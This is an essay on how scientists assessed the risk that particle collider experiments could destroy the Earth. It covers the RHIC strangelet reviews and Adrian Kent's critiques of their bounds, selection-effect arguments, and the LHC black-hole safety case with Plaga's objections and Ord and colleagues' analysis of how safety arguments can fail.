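During the Second World War, thirty years before Asilomar, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb could start a chain reaction that would consume the atmosphere or the oceans. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent wrote in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that their analysis fairly definitively refuted the idea. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues found it unreasonable to expect fusing nitrogen nuclei to sustain such a reaction. They conceded a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but gave no figure for the risk.

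In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had played a key part in the wartime analysis, about the number. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The number was worthless as an estimate of the risk, but Compton had at least given a standard of proof, which was what Rudner's question about how sure the bomb's makers had needed to be called for. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

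### The strangelet scenario

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. A letter to *Scientific American* raised the possibility of black holes, and the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the July issue that this was not credible. He also mentioned another speculative danger, from lumps of "strange" matter, but judged such a disaster "not plausible". Eric Johnson (2009) observes in *The Black Hole Case* that this attempt to calm one fear seems to have set off another. *The Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) quotes a physicist who thought any risk "astonishingly unlikely" but added, "I could not prove it".

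John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the scenarios. The laboratory thus took on a burden of persuasion. But it also chose the reviewers, nobody set a standard of proof, and engineers went on preparing the machine, so the default was to proceed. The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), concluded that observation, theory or both "firmly excluded" every scenario and that there was no reason for delay. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

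Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays almost immediately. But no two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so packing many up and down quarks together forces some into high-energy states. Turning some into strange quarks can lower the total energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the resulting strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A nucleus could not readily turn into strange matter on its own, because many quarks would have to change at the same time. But an existing small lump of strange matter, called a strangelet, might convert other matter by absorbing nuclei one after another.

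Whether it could do so depends on its electric charge. Nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would repel them and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. A negative one would attract them. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how it might sink to the centre of the Earth and keep growing until the whole planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius. Kent lists five conditions for such a disaster:

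1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Some small lumps of it are negatively charged and last long enough to do harm.
3. Colliding gold nuclei can produce one of these lumps.
4. The lump survives the further collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with nuclei, remains negative, and grows until it has consumed the Earth.

Theorists had reasons to doubt the first three conditions. Searches had found no strange matter. Small lumps should be less stable than large ones because of surface effects, much as light nuclei are less stable than iron. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would have no net charge, but strange quarks are heavier, so a strangelet should contain somewhat fewer of them and have a positive charge. Heavy-ion collisions also looked like a poor way to make anything so fragile, especially at RHIC's energies. But Kent thought that if the first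 three conditions did hold, the last two would also be plausible.

### What the Moon's survival rules out

The panel wanted physical evidence as well as theory. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei travelling close to the speed of light. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains iron, so collisions somewhat like RHIC's have been happening there for about five billion years.

Let q be the chance that one collision produces a strangelet that survives and starts converting matter. RHIC's planned ten-year run involved about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the probability of catastrophe is p = 2 × 10¹¹ × q. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon at or above the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. A strangelet made there would move fast and often break up before coming to rest. To allow for this, Busza and colleagues divided the number of collisions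 by a million, which leaves 10²². These should have produced 10²² × q dangerous strangelets, and since the Moon still exists, that number is probably not much above one. So q is at most about 10⁻²², and p is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion.

The result depends heavily on which natural collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's:

| Collisions on the Moon treated as equivalent | Effective number | Bound on p for ten years |
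|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no bound) |

The panel took the bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ most seriously, because theory suggested that lower energies favour strangelets and that iron is a reasonable stand-in for gold. If only collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's own energy count, the Moon provides no evidence about the risk.

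All these figures are risk bounds, meaning upper limits on the true probability, not estimates of it. A driver who has crossed a bridge 1,000 times can infer that it probably collapses less often than a few times in 1,000 crossings, but has no reason to think the true rate is close to that limit. Similarly, the Moon's survival is compatible with a risk of zero, and Kent says the risk is zero if current theory is right.

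Dar and two colleagues, who all worked in CERN's theory division, saw another gap in the lunar argument. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, and everything produced flies off near the speed of light. If strangelets formed only at the centre of a collision, all those on the Moon might break up while those at RHIC survived.

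They therefore turned to rare collisions in space between two cosmic rays travelling in opposite directions at similar speeds. Slow strangelets from such collisions would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed a star. The gas that forms a star like the Sun would contain on average 10¹⁶ × q of them. One strangelet could convert the star, releasing enough energy to look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had increased that rate by half. This puts q below about 10⁻¹⁹ and p below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, for the ten-year run. If strangelets consumed stars and planets slowly, the bound on p was 2 × 10⁻⁶.

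Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". In a criminal court, that standard would allow an error rate of several percent, if Blackstone's ratio is any guide. They also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their bound allows, one catastrophe would be expected in that time, and the chance of destroying the Earth would be 63%.

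The supernova figures also depend on assumptions as well as observation. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways they could fail. Dar and colleagues had assumed that strangelets moving slower than 10% of the speed of light survive collisions with hydrogen, as nuclei do. If the true limit were 3% of the speed of light, their bound would be about 37 times weaker. A strangelet might also last long enough to start converting the Earth but decay during the millions of years before it could join a star. Or it might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main element in interstellar gas, yet grow dangerously among heavier nuclei. No evidence favoured any of these possibilities. But anyone who offers 2 × 10⁻⁸ as a ceiling has to be at least that confident that they are all false, and neither group had tried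 to justify such confidence.

### The revised report

In its first version, the panel had instead expressed the lunar evidence as the number of dangerous strangelets the Moon would have accumulated if RHIC were going to produce one. The estimates, which used a harsher allowance for break-up, were about 10,000 for iron at RHIC's energy and about 50,000 for gold hitting iron at the lower energy. Busza and colleagues wrote that these cases left "a comfortable margin of error".

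Kent pointed out that the first of these figures implies a bound of only 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. In a note added in 2015 he guessed at how the confusion arose. If catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them would be e^(−10,000), effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore excludes only a near-certain catastrophe, though such a tiny probability makes the evidence look overwhelming. If the chance at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon would have survived with probability e⁻¹, or 37%.

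The same is true of the improved figures in the later version. If the risk were 10⁻⁵, the Moon would still have a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. Rejecting a hypothesis with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three lunar strangelets, which weakens the bound to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The change is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it weakens the safety argument.

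After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the remark about a comfortable margin. They said they were not trying to decide what risk would be acceptable or to weigh its probability against its consequences. They acknowledged that, under sufficiently contrived assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They still found the theoretical case compelling, and noted that finding a way around a bound does not make strangelets more likely.

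The correction was scientifically sound, but it did not change the decision. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to have it reauthorised. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version. The laboratory had met its burden with one theoretical argument and one observational argument, and after the panel weakened the observational one, nobody asked whether the theoretical one was enough.

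### Kent's arithmetic

Kent's main complaint was that nobody had said how small the risk needed to be. He started with expected deaths, the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill, which was six billion at the time. The supernova bound gives

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths.

The lunar bound of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Even the panel's preferred bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ allows up to 0.12, the same expected toll as about a one-in-eight chance of killing one person.

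Kent argued that when the only reassurance is an upper bound on the risk, the experiment should be judged as if the risk were exactly that high. He was sure that the government would not have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He reasoned that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing all six billion people, which averages 120 deaths, should be at least as bad, since people generally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average and the six-billionth death is no less serious than the first.

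He then compared the bounds with British radiation policy. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing risk until the chance of serious harm to the most exposed people was below 1 in a million a year. Such accidents would typically kill about five people. A collider catastrophe would kill six billion, about a billion times as many, so under a consistent policy the risk would have to be a billion times smaller, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The supernova bound, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times that limit.

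Extinction would also prevent future lives. If ten billion people live at any one time, each for a century, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, about 10¹⁷ people have yet to live. That is ten million times the present population in Kent's round figures, so the acceptable risk falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admitted that this calculation was crude and controversial, and that people disagree about whether preventing a life is a loss comparable to ending one.

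Even the less extreme figure depends mostly on scaling the limit from five deaths to six billion. The radiation limit restricts the risk to each individual. At the supernova bound, each person's chance of dying because of RHIC would be at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, 500 times lower than the board's target. RHIC fails the test only if the limit must also become stricter in proportion to the number of people who would die together. Kent has good reasons for this principle, but it is his own and not part of the radiation rules.

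### The replies

Álvaro De Rújula, a co-author of the supernova paper, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply a bound on the risk by the world's population. He was right if he meant that the result, 120 deaths, is not a forecast, but Kent had presented it as an upper limit. Multiplying a probability by a loss is the usual way to compare risks, and Learned Hand used it in a case about a barge. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of death is about what an American faces from sharks in a year, and most people ignore that risk, but a collider catastrophe would kill everyone at once.

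Busza and colleagues gave a better answer. They argued that theory rules out a disaster regardless of the evidence from the Moon, because several separate arguments would all have to be wrong for one to happen. How reassuring this is depends on how likely each argument is to be wrong. Suppose a cautious physicist gives each of the first three conditions on Kent's list a 1% chance. If they are independent, p is 10⁻⁶, which means 6,000 expected deaths. For p to be 10⁻¹⁴ over the ten-year run, each would need a chance of about 1 in 46,000. Physicists may well have been that confident in ruling out some of them, especially the production of large strangelets in high-energy collisions. But the conditions are not fully independent, because the arguments against them use approximate calculations from the same theory of quarks. Dar and colleagues did not think this theory could settle whether strangelets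 are stable. In his letter, Wilczek had called making one at RHIC a "speculative but quite respectable possibility".

The theoretical case was probably the best reason to believe that RHIC was safe. It was weaker as a public argument because it gave no numerical estimate of the risk, so outsiders had to trust the experts' confidence. It also did not address how often reasoning of this quality turns out to be wrong. This problem of argument failure came up again with CERN's next collider.

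Another objection is that Kent counts the harm and ignores the benefits. The threshold p* = C / H includes both. If giving up RHIC would have cost $1 billion (an invented figure), and each life is valued at $10 million, as in the virus experiment earlier, the loss of six billion people comes to $6 × 10¹⁶ and p* is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ for the whole run. The supernova bound is almost exactly at that threshold, while 10⁻⁵ is about 600 times above it. Kent's radiation comparison gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁴ over ten years, which is more than a million times stricter than p*.

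The difference arises because the radiation target has little to do with a project's value. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing five people has an expected cost of $50, and a collider might reasonably be worth more than $50 a year. So the objection seriously weakens the case for the 10⁻¹⁵ figure if only living people count. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future people count at the same value, p* falls to 10⁻¹⁵ for the run, and the supernova bound is again far too weak. Kent accepted that benefits matter, including the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. He replied that benefits could justify taking a risk but could not make it negligible, and that the laboratory had publicly defended RHIC as having negligible risk.

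Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN considered comparing the risk from RHIC with the risk from asteroids. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive, Kent put the natural extinction risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year. The supernova bound narrowly fails at 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the lunar bound of 10⁻⁵ fails by a factor of 1,000. Only the panel's preferred bound passes, and it depends on accepting iron at lower energies as a substitute for gold.

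Even if the collider were clearly less risky than natural hazards such as asteroids, that would do little to show that its risk was acceptable. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Asteroid impacts are also partly avoidable, because astronomers can look for asteroids and engineers can try to deflect them. The comparison helps show which risks deserve attention first, but not whether a new risk is worth taking, because that depends on what people get in return.

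Critics told Kent that his standards were utopian and would halt much of human activity. He answered that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened RHIC's risk bounds. That is plausible for a factor of a thousand or so, but much less plausible for a bound of 10⁻²² a year, because similar collisions may not have occurred naturally often enough to support it. In practice only theory could meet such a standard, and Kent himself had explained why theory is hard to trust at that level of precision.

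### Setting the standard beforehand

Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on acceptable limits on risk before any particular experiment was at stake. Well before an experiment, experts with nothing to gain from the result would begin studying whether it could meet those limits. He also suggested appointing one team to argue that the experiment was safe and another to look for flaws in that argument. The judge Richard Posner later proposed a permanent board to review catastrophic risks.

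The asteroid test shows why it matters when a laboratory chooses its standard for acceptable risk. A Brookhaven memo discussed the test in February 2000, after both groups had published their figures. A laboratory that chooses a standard that late can keep looking until it finds one the project passes, and even an honest choice will look suspicious. Kent did not expect everyone to agree on a single number such as 10⁻²⁰. But Compton had stated a limit in 1959, if only in retrospect, and even a rough range agreed in 1995 would have let Brookhaven's panel judge whether its bounds were strong enough.

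A standard set in advance would also have needed to cover changes to the machine. The bounds assume 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions and rise in proportion to that number. Robert-Demolaize's *The Luminosity Upgrade at RHIC* describes improvements that raised the average collision rate to 25 times the original design, and CERN Courier's *RHIC's new gold record* (2014) reports that rate for that year's gold run. Ten years at that rate would raise the supernova bound from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the ceiling on expected deaths from 120 to 3,000. RHIC ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) reports that in the final run a single detector recorded 40 billion images of the matter produced in gold collisions. That is a fifth of the collisions originally planned for ten years.

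### Survival as biased evidence

The Earth's survival through RHIC's quarter-century of operation is a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe was, because nobody would be around to record it if a strangelet had destroyed the planet. Any living observer will find a record of survival, whether catastrophes are rare or common. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that it heavily skews what the Earth's past can reveal about catastrophes in general.

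The Brookhaven panel also considered vacuum decay, in which a collision tips empty space into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The panel put the risk from RHIC's gold collisions below 2 × 10⁻²⁶, because cosmic rays have collided so often in the part of the universe that could have affected us. That bound would satisfy even Kent's strictest standard. But the panel took our existence as evidence that no such decay had happened, and we would exist to observe this even if most regions like ours had been destroyed. The evidence from the Moon's survival may have a milder form of the same bias, because a Moon that turned into strange matter could have taken the Earth with it. The count of supernovae in distant galaxies avoids this bias, because those explosions don't threaten the people observing them.

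In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence free of this bias. For strangelets and black holes, they used other planets and very old stars, which could have been destroyed without harming us. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see many stars more than ten billion years old.

That approach cannot work for vacuum decay, because the first visible sign would arrive with the destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If catastrophes often sterilised regions of space, few regions would survive long enough to form late planets, and most observers would live on early ones. Tegmark and Bostrom compared the Earth's date with a model of planet formation and ruled out, with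 99.9% confidence, an average interval between catastrophes of less than 1.1 billion years. This gave a natural rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ a year. They then assumed that dangerous collisions occur at least 1,000 times more often in nature than in accelerators, which gave a bound of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators. They called this "reassuringly small".

In a reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent found an error in Tegmark and Bostrom's argument. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate and observers take equally long to evolve on early and late planets, both kinds of planet have the same chance of lasting until observers appear. The rate therefore can't be inferred from the Earth's formation date. Tegmark and Bostrom's formula works only if a catastrophe can also sterilise a place before any planet exists there. A strangelet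 that passed through a cloud of gas billions of years before the Sun formed would be unlikely to still be there when the Earth formed.

Because of this, the argument fails as a general method. It is weakened less for vacuum decay, the case that most needed it, because vacuum decay would destroy a region of space whether or not a planet had formed there. The evidence from planets and old stars also still holds. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. On the Brookhaven panel's more conservative assumptions, natural events might outnumber artificial ones by only ten to one, which weakens the accelerator bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He did not find even 10⁻¹² reassuring, because it is still 1,000 times his figure from radiation policy.

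Direct searches for strangelets avoid the selection effect, because a positively charged strangelet would be harmless and physicists could detect and report one. Jack Sandweiss, one of the four members of the Brookhaven panel, later led such a search, which found no candidates, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. This is modest evidence that colliders do not make strangelets of any kind, but it was available only after the collisions.

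## The Large Hadron Collider reviews: safety arguments that changed

Brookhaven's panel also briefly considered black holes. Busza and colleagues roughly estimated that gravity in RHIC's collisions was far too weak to form one, and the margin was so large that they saw no point in refining the estimate. They called a dangerous collider "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who took the strangelet danger seriously, agreed that simple calculations ruled black holes out. *The Black Hole Case* points out that those calculations assumed space has only the three familiar dimensions.

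Within two years theorists had explored what would happen if space has more than three dimensions. Some theories include extra dimensions that are too small to notice. In ordinary space, gravity becomes four times as strong when the distance between two objects halves. With two extra dimensions, it becomes 16 times as strong at distances smaller than those dimensions, so colliding particles might get close enough to form a microscopic black hole. *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories* (Giddings and Thomas 2001) described this possibility, and another team made similar predictions. CERN was then building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva meant to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider. Steven Giddings thought it might produce one black hole every second.

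### The evaporation argument

CERN asked six physicists, one of whom worked there, for a new safety study. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) accepted that the LHC would make black holes if the new theories were right, but argued that the black holes would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that smaller ones are hotter and vanish faster. One made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, far too short a time to swallow anything.

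Nobody had detected Hawking radiation. William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect* (2004) that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Other physicists had already expressed doubts, but Unruh had helped to establish the theory. When opponents of the LHC cited the paper, he told *The New York Times* that they had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. In 2007 he called Hawking's original derivation "nonsense" but the effect "almost certainly right".

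Unruh's doubts were therefore mostly about the proof, not the conclusion. They still mattered, because the 2003 study had no other argument that black holes would be harmless. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, also points out that the LHC might provide the first test of Hawking's prediction, so CERN was defending the experiment with physics that the experiment could help to confirm.

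### Why the Earth's survival was not enough

In 2007, with the machine nearly finished, CERN set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group. Most of the black hole argument in its report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), came from a longer paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist and member of the group. Both documents still begin with evaporation, although Johnson writes that CERN had by then stopped relying on it. They also give a simpler reason to expect black holes to decay, since anything quarks can make by colliding should be able to turn back into quarks. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano then supposed that these arguments for decay were wrong and worked out what a stable black hole would do.

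The usual safety argument was that cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions without destroying the Earth. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the collider's lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the same collision energy have struck the Earth, which Ellis and colleagues equated to roughly 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

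But, as with strangelets, the black holes that cosmic rays made would fly on at nearly the speed of light, while a few from the LHC's head-on collisions might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The Earth's survival is therefore good evidence of the LHC's safety only if the Earth can also stop the fast black holes.

Whether the Earth would stop a black hole made by cosmic rays depends on the black hole's electric charge. Most would be charged, at least at first, because the quarks that form them are charged. Electrical drag would stop a charged black hole of up to about 7 TeV inside the Earth, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both bodies have lasted for billions of years, so stable charged black holes can't be dangerous. Only gravity would act on a neutral black hole, so it would collide with something about once while crossing the whole planet and would most likely carry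 on into space.

A black hole might become neutral through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles. This process depends on quantum principles similar to those behind Hawking radiation. A black hole would therefore be dangerous only if evaporation failed while the closely related Schwinger mechanism still worked. If both failed, the black hole would stay charged, and the Earth's survival would be good evidence of safety after all. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which only evaporation fails, but they could not strictly rule one out.

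### Eight white dwarfs

A neutral, stable black hole trapped in the Earth would start out much smaller than an atomic nucleus and would rarely meet anything to absorb. How fast it grew would depend on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which the extra dimensions no longer strengthen gravity. If that radius is below about 20 nanometres, roughly the width of a hundred atoms, the black hole could not grow significantly before the Sun died. With a larger radius it might grow faster, and in the worst case, with a single extra dimension, it would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

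To exclude the faster cases, Giddings and Mangano needed objects dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. Neutron stars are the densest, but most have magnetic fields so strong that cosmic rays would lose much of their energy on the way in, and the collisions might be weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs, the burnt-out remains of stars like the Sun, are less dense, and many are also strongly magnetic. A useful one has to be massive enough to trap the black holes, weakly magnetic enough to let the cosmic rays through, and old enough that the black holes would already have destroyed it. Giddings and Mangano found eight white dwarfs that appeared to qualify.

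Because such stars still exist, Giddings and Mangano concluded that stable black holes of this kind cannot exist if the crossover radius is above about 1.5 nanometres. If the radius is below 20 nanometres, the black holes would grow too slowly to matter, so the two arguments together cover every possible radius and overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Giddings and Mangano also tried to make pessimistic assumptions throughout, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star.

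At a conference in Oxford, Mangano said that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that one of these white dwarfs would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. This is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, not the probability of the danger, a distinction that had already caused trouble at Brookhaven. The evidence is much stronger than it was for strangelets, because the theories that allow black holes also predict how often cosmic rays should make them. But the figure means little if the calculations of how black holes form, stop and grow contain a serious mistake.

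### Plaga's objections

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked as a civil servant in Germany, argued that the safety reviews left out some dangers. His paper *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) raised two separate objections. The first used a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a small black hole evaporates far more slowly than in Hawking's theory but radiates more as it grows.

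Plaga calculated that such a black hole, once trapped in the Earth, could reach a mass of about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. Its radiation would then push back on the surrounding matter, so the black hole would absorb only as much as it gave off, about half a kilogram a second. It would release the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second for longer than the Sun will last. Inside a white dwarf, the same black hole would produce only about one ten-thousandth of the power the star loses by cooling, so astronomers would not notice it. The survival of the eight stars would then be no evidence that the LHC was safe.

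Plaga's other objection was that Giddings and Mangano had left out the lightest black holes. They had considered only those with at least three times the minimum energy at which gravity becomes strong, because existing theory is unreliable below that level. Plaga thought this sensible in ordinary research but not in a safety argument, since the LHC might make the lighter ones anyway. If these interacted with matter less than expected, they might pass through a white dwarf. With two extra dimensions, a tenfold reduction in interaction would be enough to undermine the argument.

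Plaga suggested that CERN run the machine but increase its energy in steps of about a factor of two, checking for danger before each increase. The experiments planned to record and analyse only one collision in ten million, and he wanted them to examine more. He also wanted detectors that could recognise a long-lived black hole immediately, so that operators could stop the beams. Under his proposals, the default would have been to proceed under limits, much as it was after Asilomar, whose statement he cited as a precedent.

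Giddings and Mangano responded within three weeks, shortly before the planned start-up. In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), they said that Plaga had combined two incompatible descriptions. His black hole had a radius of about 10⁻⁷ metres, but he had given it the radiation of an ordinary black hole of the same mass, which would be far smaller and hotter. For a black hole of that radius, the standard formula gives a tenth of a microwatt, about 10²³ times lower than Plaga's figure.

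Plaga answered that he had used Casadio and Harms's formula on purpose, and that his critics were insisting on the standard theory. This only partly meets the criticism, because the model was supposed to weaken the radiation but made it enormously stronger at this size. Plaga also acknowledged that nobody knew whether the ordinary formula, which he had used to set the scale, held for black holes of intermediate size.

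In 2009 Casadio, Harms and a colleague argued from their own model that a black hole would not grow catastrophically. Plaga found that their calculations broadly agreed with his except on the value of one parameter, a critical mass. They had assumed that it was below 10,000 kilograms, in which case the black hole disappears before it can grow. Plaga replied that experiments still allowed values up to about 110,000 kilograms. Since nobody had measured the parameter, the disagreement was partly about whether the burden of proof was on Casadio's group to justify excluding the higher values or on Plaga to justify taking them seriously.

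Giddings and Mangano did not mention the objection about light black holes in their reply, and *The Black Hole Case* reported in 2009 that CERN had never answered it. The objection exposes a gap in the white-dwarf argument but is not evidence of danger, because the black holes would still have to be long-lived, neutral and fast-growing to be dangerous. But if CERN bore the burden of persuasion, it should have given Plaga at least a short answer.

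### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a safety argument in which nobody has found a mistake may contain one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters so much when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. X can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is not. The probability of the first is P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) is the chance of X given A. The second has the same form, and adding them gives

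P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total, whereas checking the argument could reduce it a great deal.

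Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but physicists also make mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The argument about strangelets and supernovae used to defend RHIC had around 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect in the Brookhaven reasoning.

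The 2008 safety case for the LHC was better protected against an error in any one argument because it used several in sequence, an approach Ord and colleagues praised. If black holes do not evaporate, they should keep their charge and stop in the Earth or the Sun. If they lose their charge, the white dwarfs provide evidence against the dangerous ones. If three independent arguments each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But arguments from the same people and the same theory are rarely independent. If the second and third each had a 1-in-10 chance of failing once those before them had failed, the combined chance would be 1 in 100,000.

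Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought that the report should not be the final word. They used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, equivalent to a loss of $10 billion at the earlier figure of $10 million per life. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, then has to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument for it.

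The result depends heavily on that number. In the table below, the first two rows follow their examples and the last two use invented figures.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Added risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | About 1 in 7 million | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 65 |
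| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |

A figure well below 0.15% may be easier to defend than Ord and colleagues suggest. They count any serious error as a failure of the argument, but an error in the white-dwarf calculation would not affect the reasons for expecting black holes to evaporate. A disaster would also require extra dimensions of the right size, so a physicist could reasonably conclude that it remains very unlikely even after one part of the case has failed. CERN could have made this argument with numbers, but it chose not to discuss probabilities.

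Some critics thought the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody knows of a way a pencil could do so, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. For the LHC, physicists had published at least part of a mechanism for disaster, which was enough to meet a burden of production but did little to show how large the risk was.

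### The reviewers and their wording

Johnson was more concerned about who had checked the case for the LHC. *The Black Hole Case* says that all five members of the 2008 safety group came from CERN's theory division. The first version of their report listed them that way, but the revised version gives Igor Tkachev only a Moscow affiliation. Giddings worked in California, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position. CERN's governing council requested an independent opinion, which came from a panel of five that included the Dutch Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. But the resulting *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* was still the work of CERN's own Scientific Policy Committee. Outsiders saw the two safety papers only after that review, less than three months before the planned start-up.

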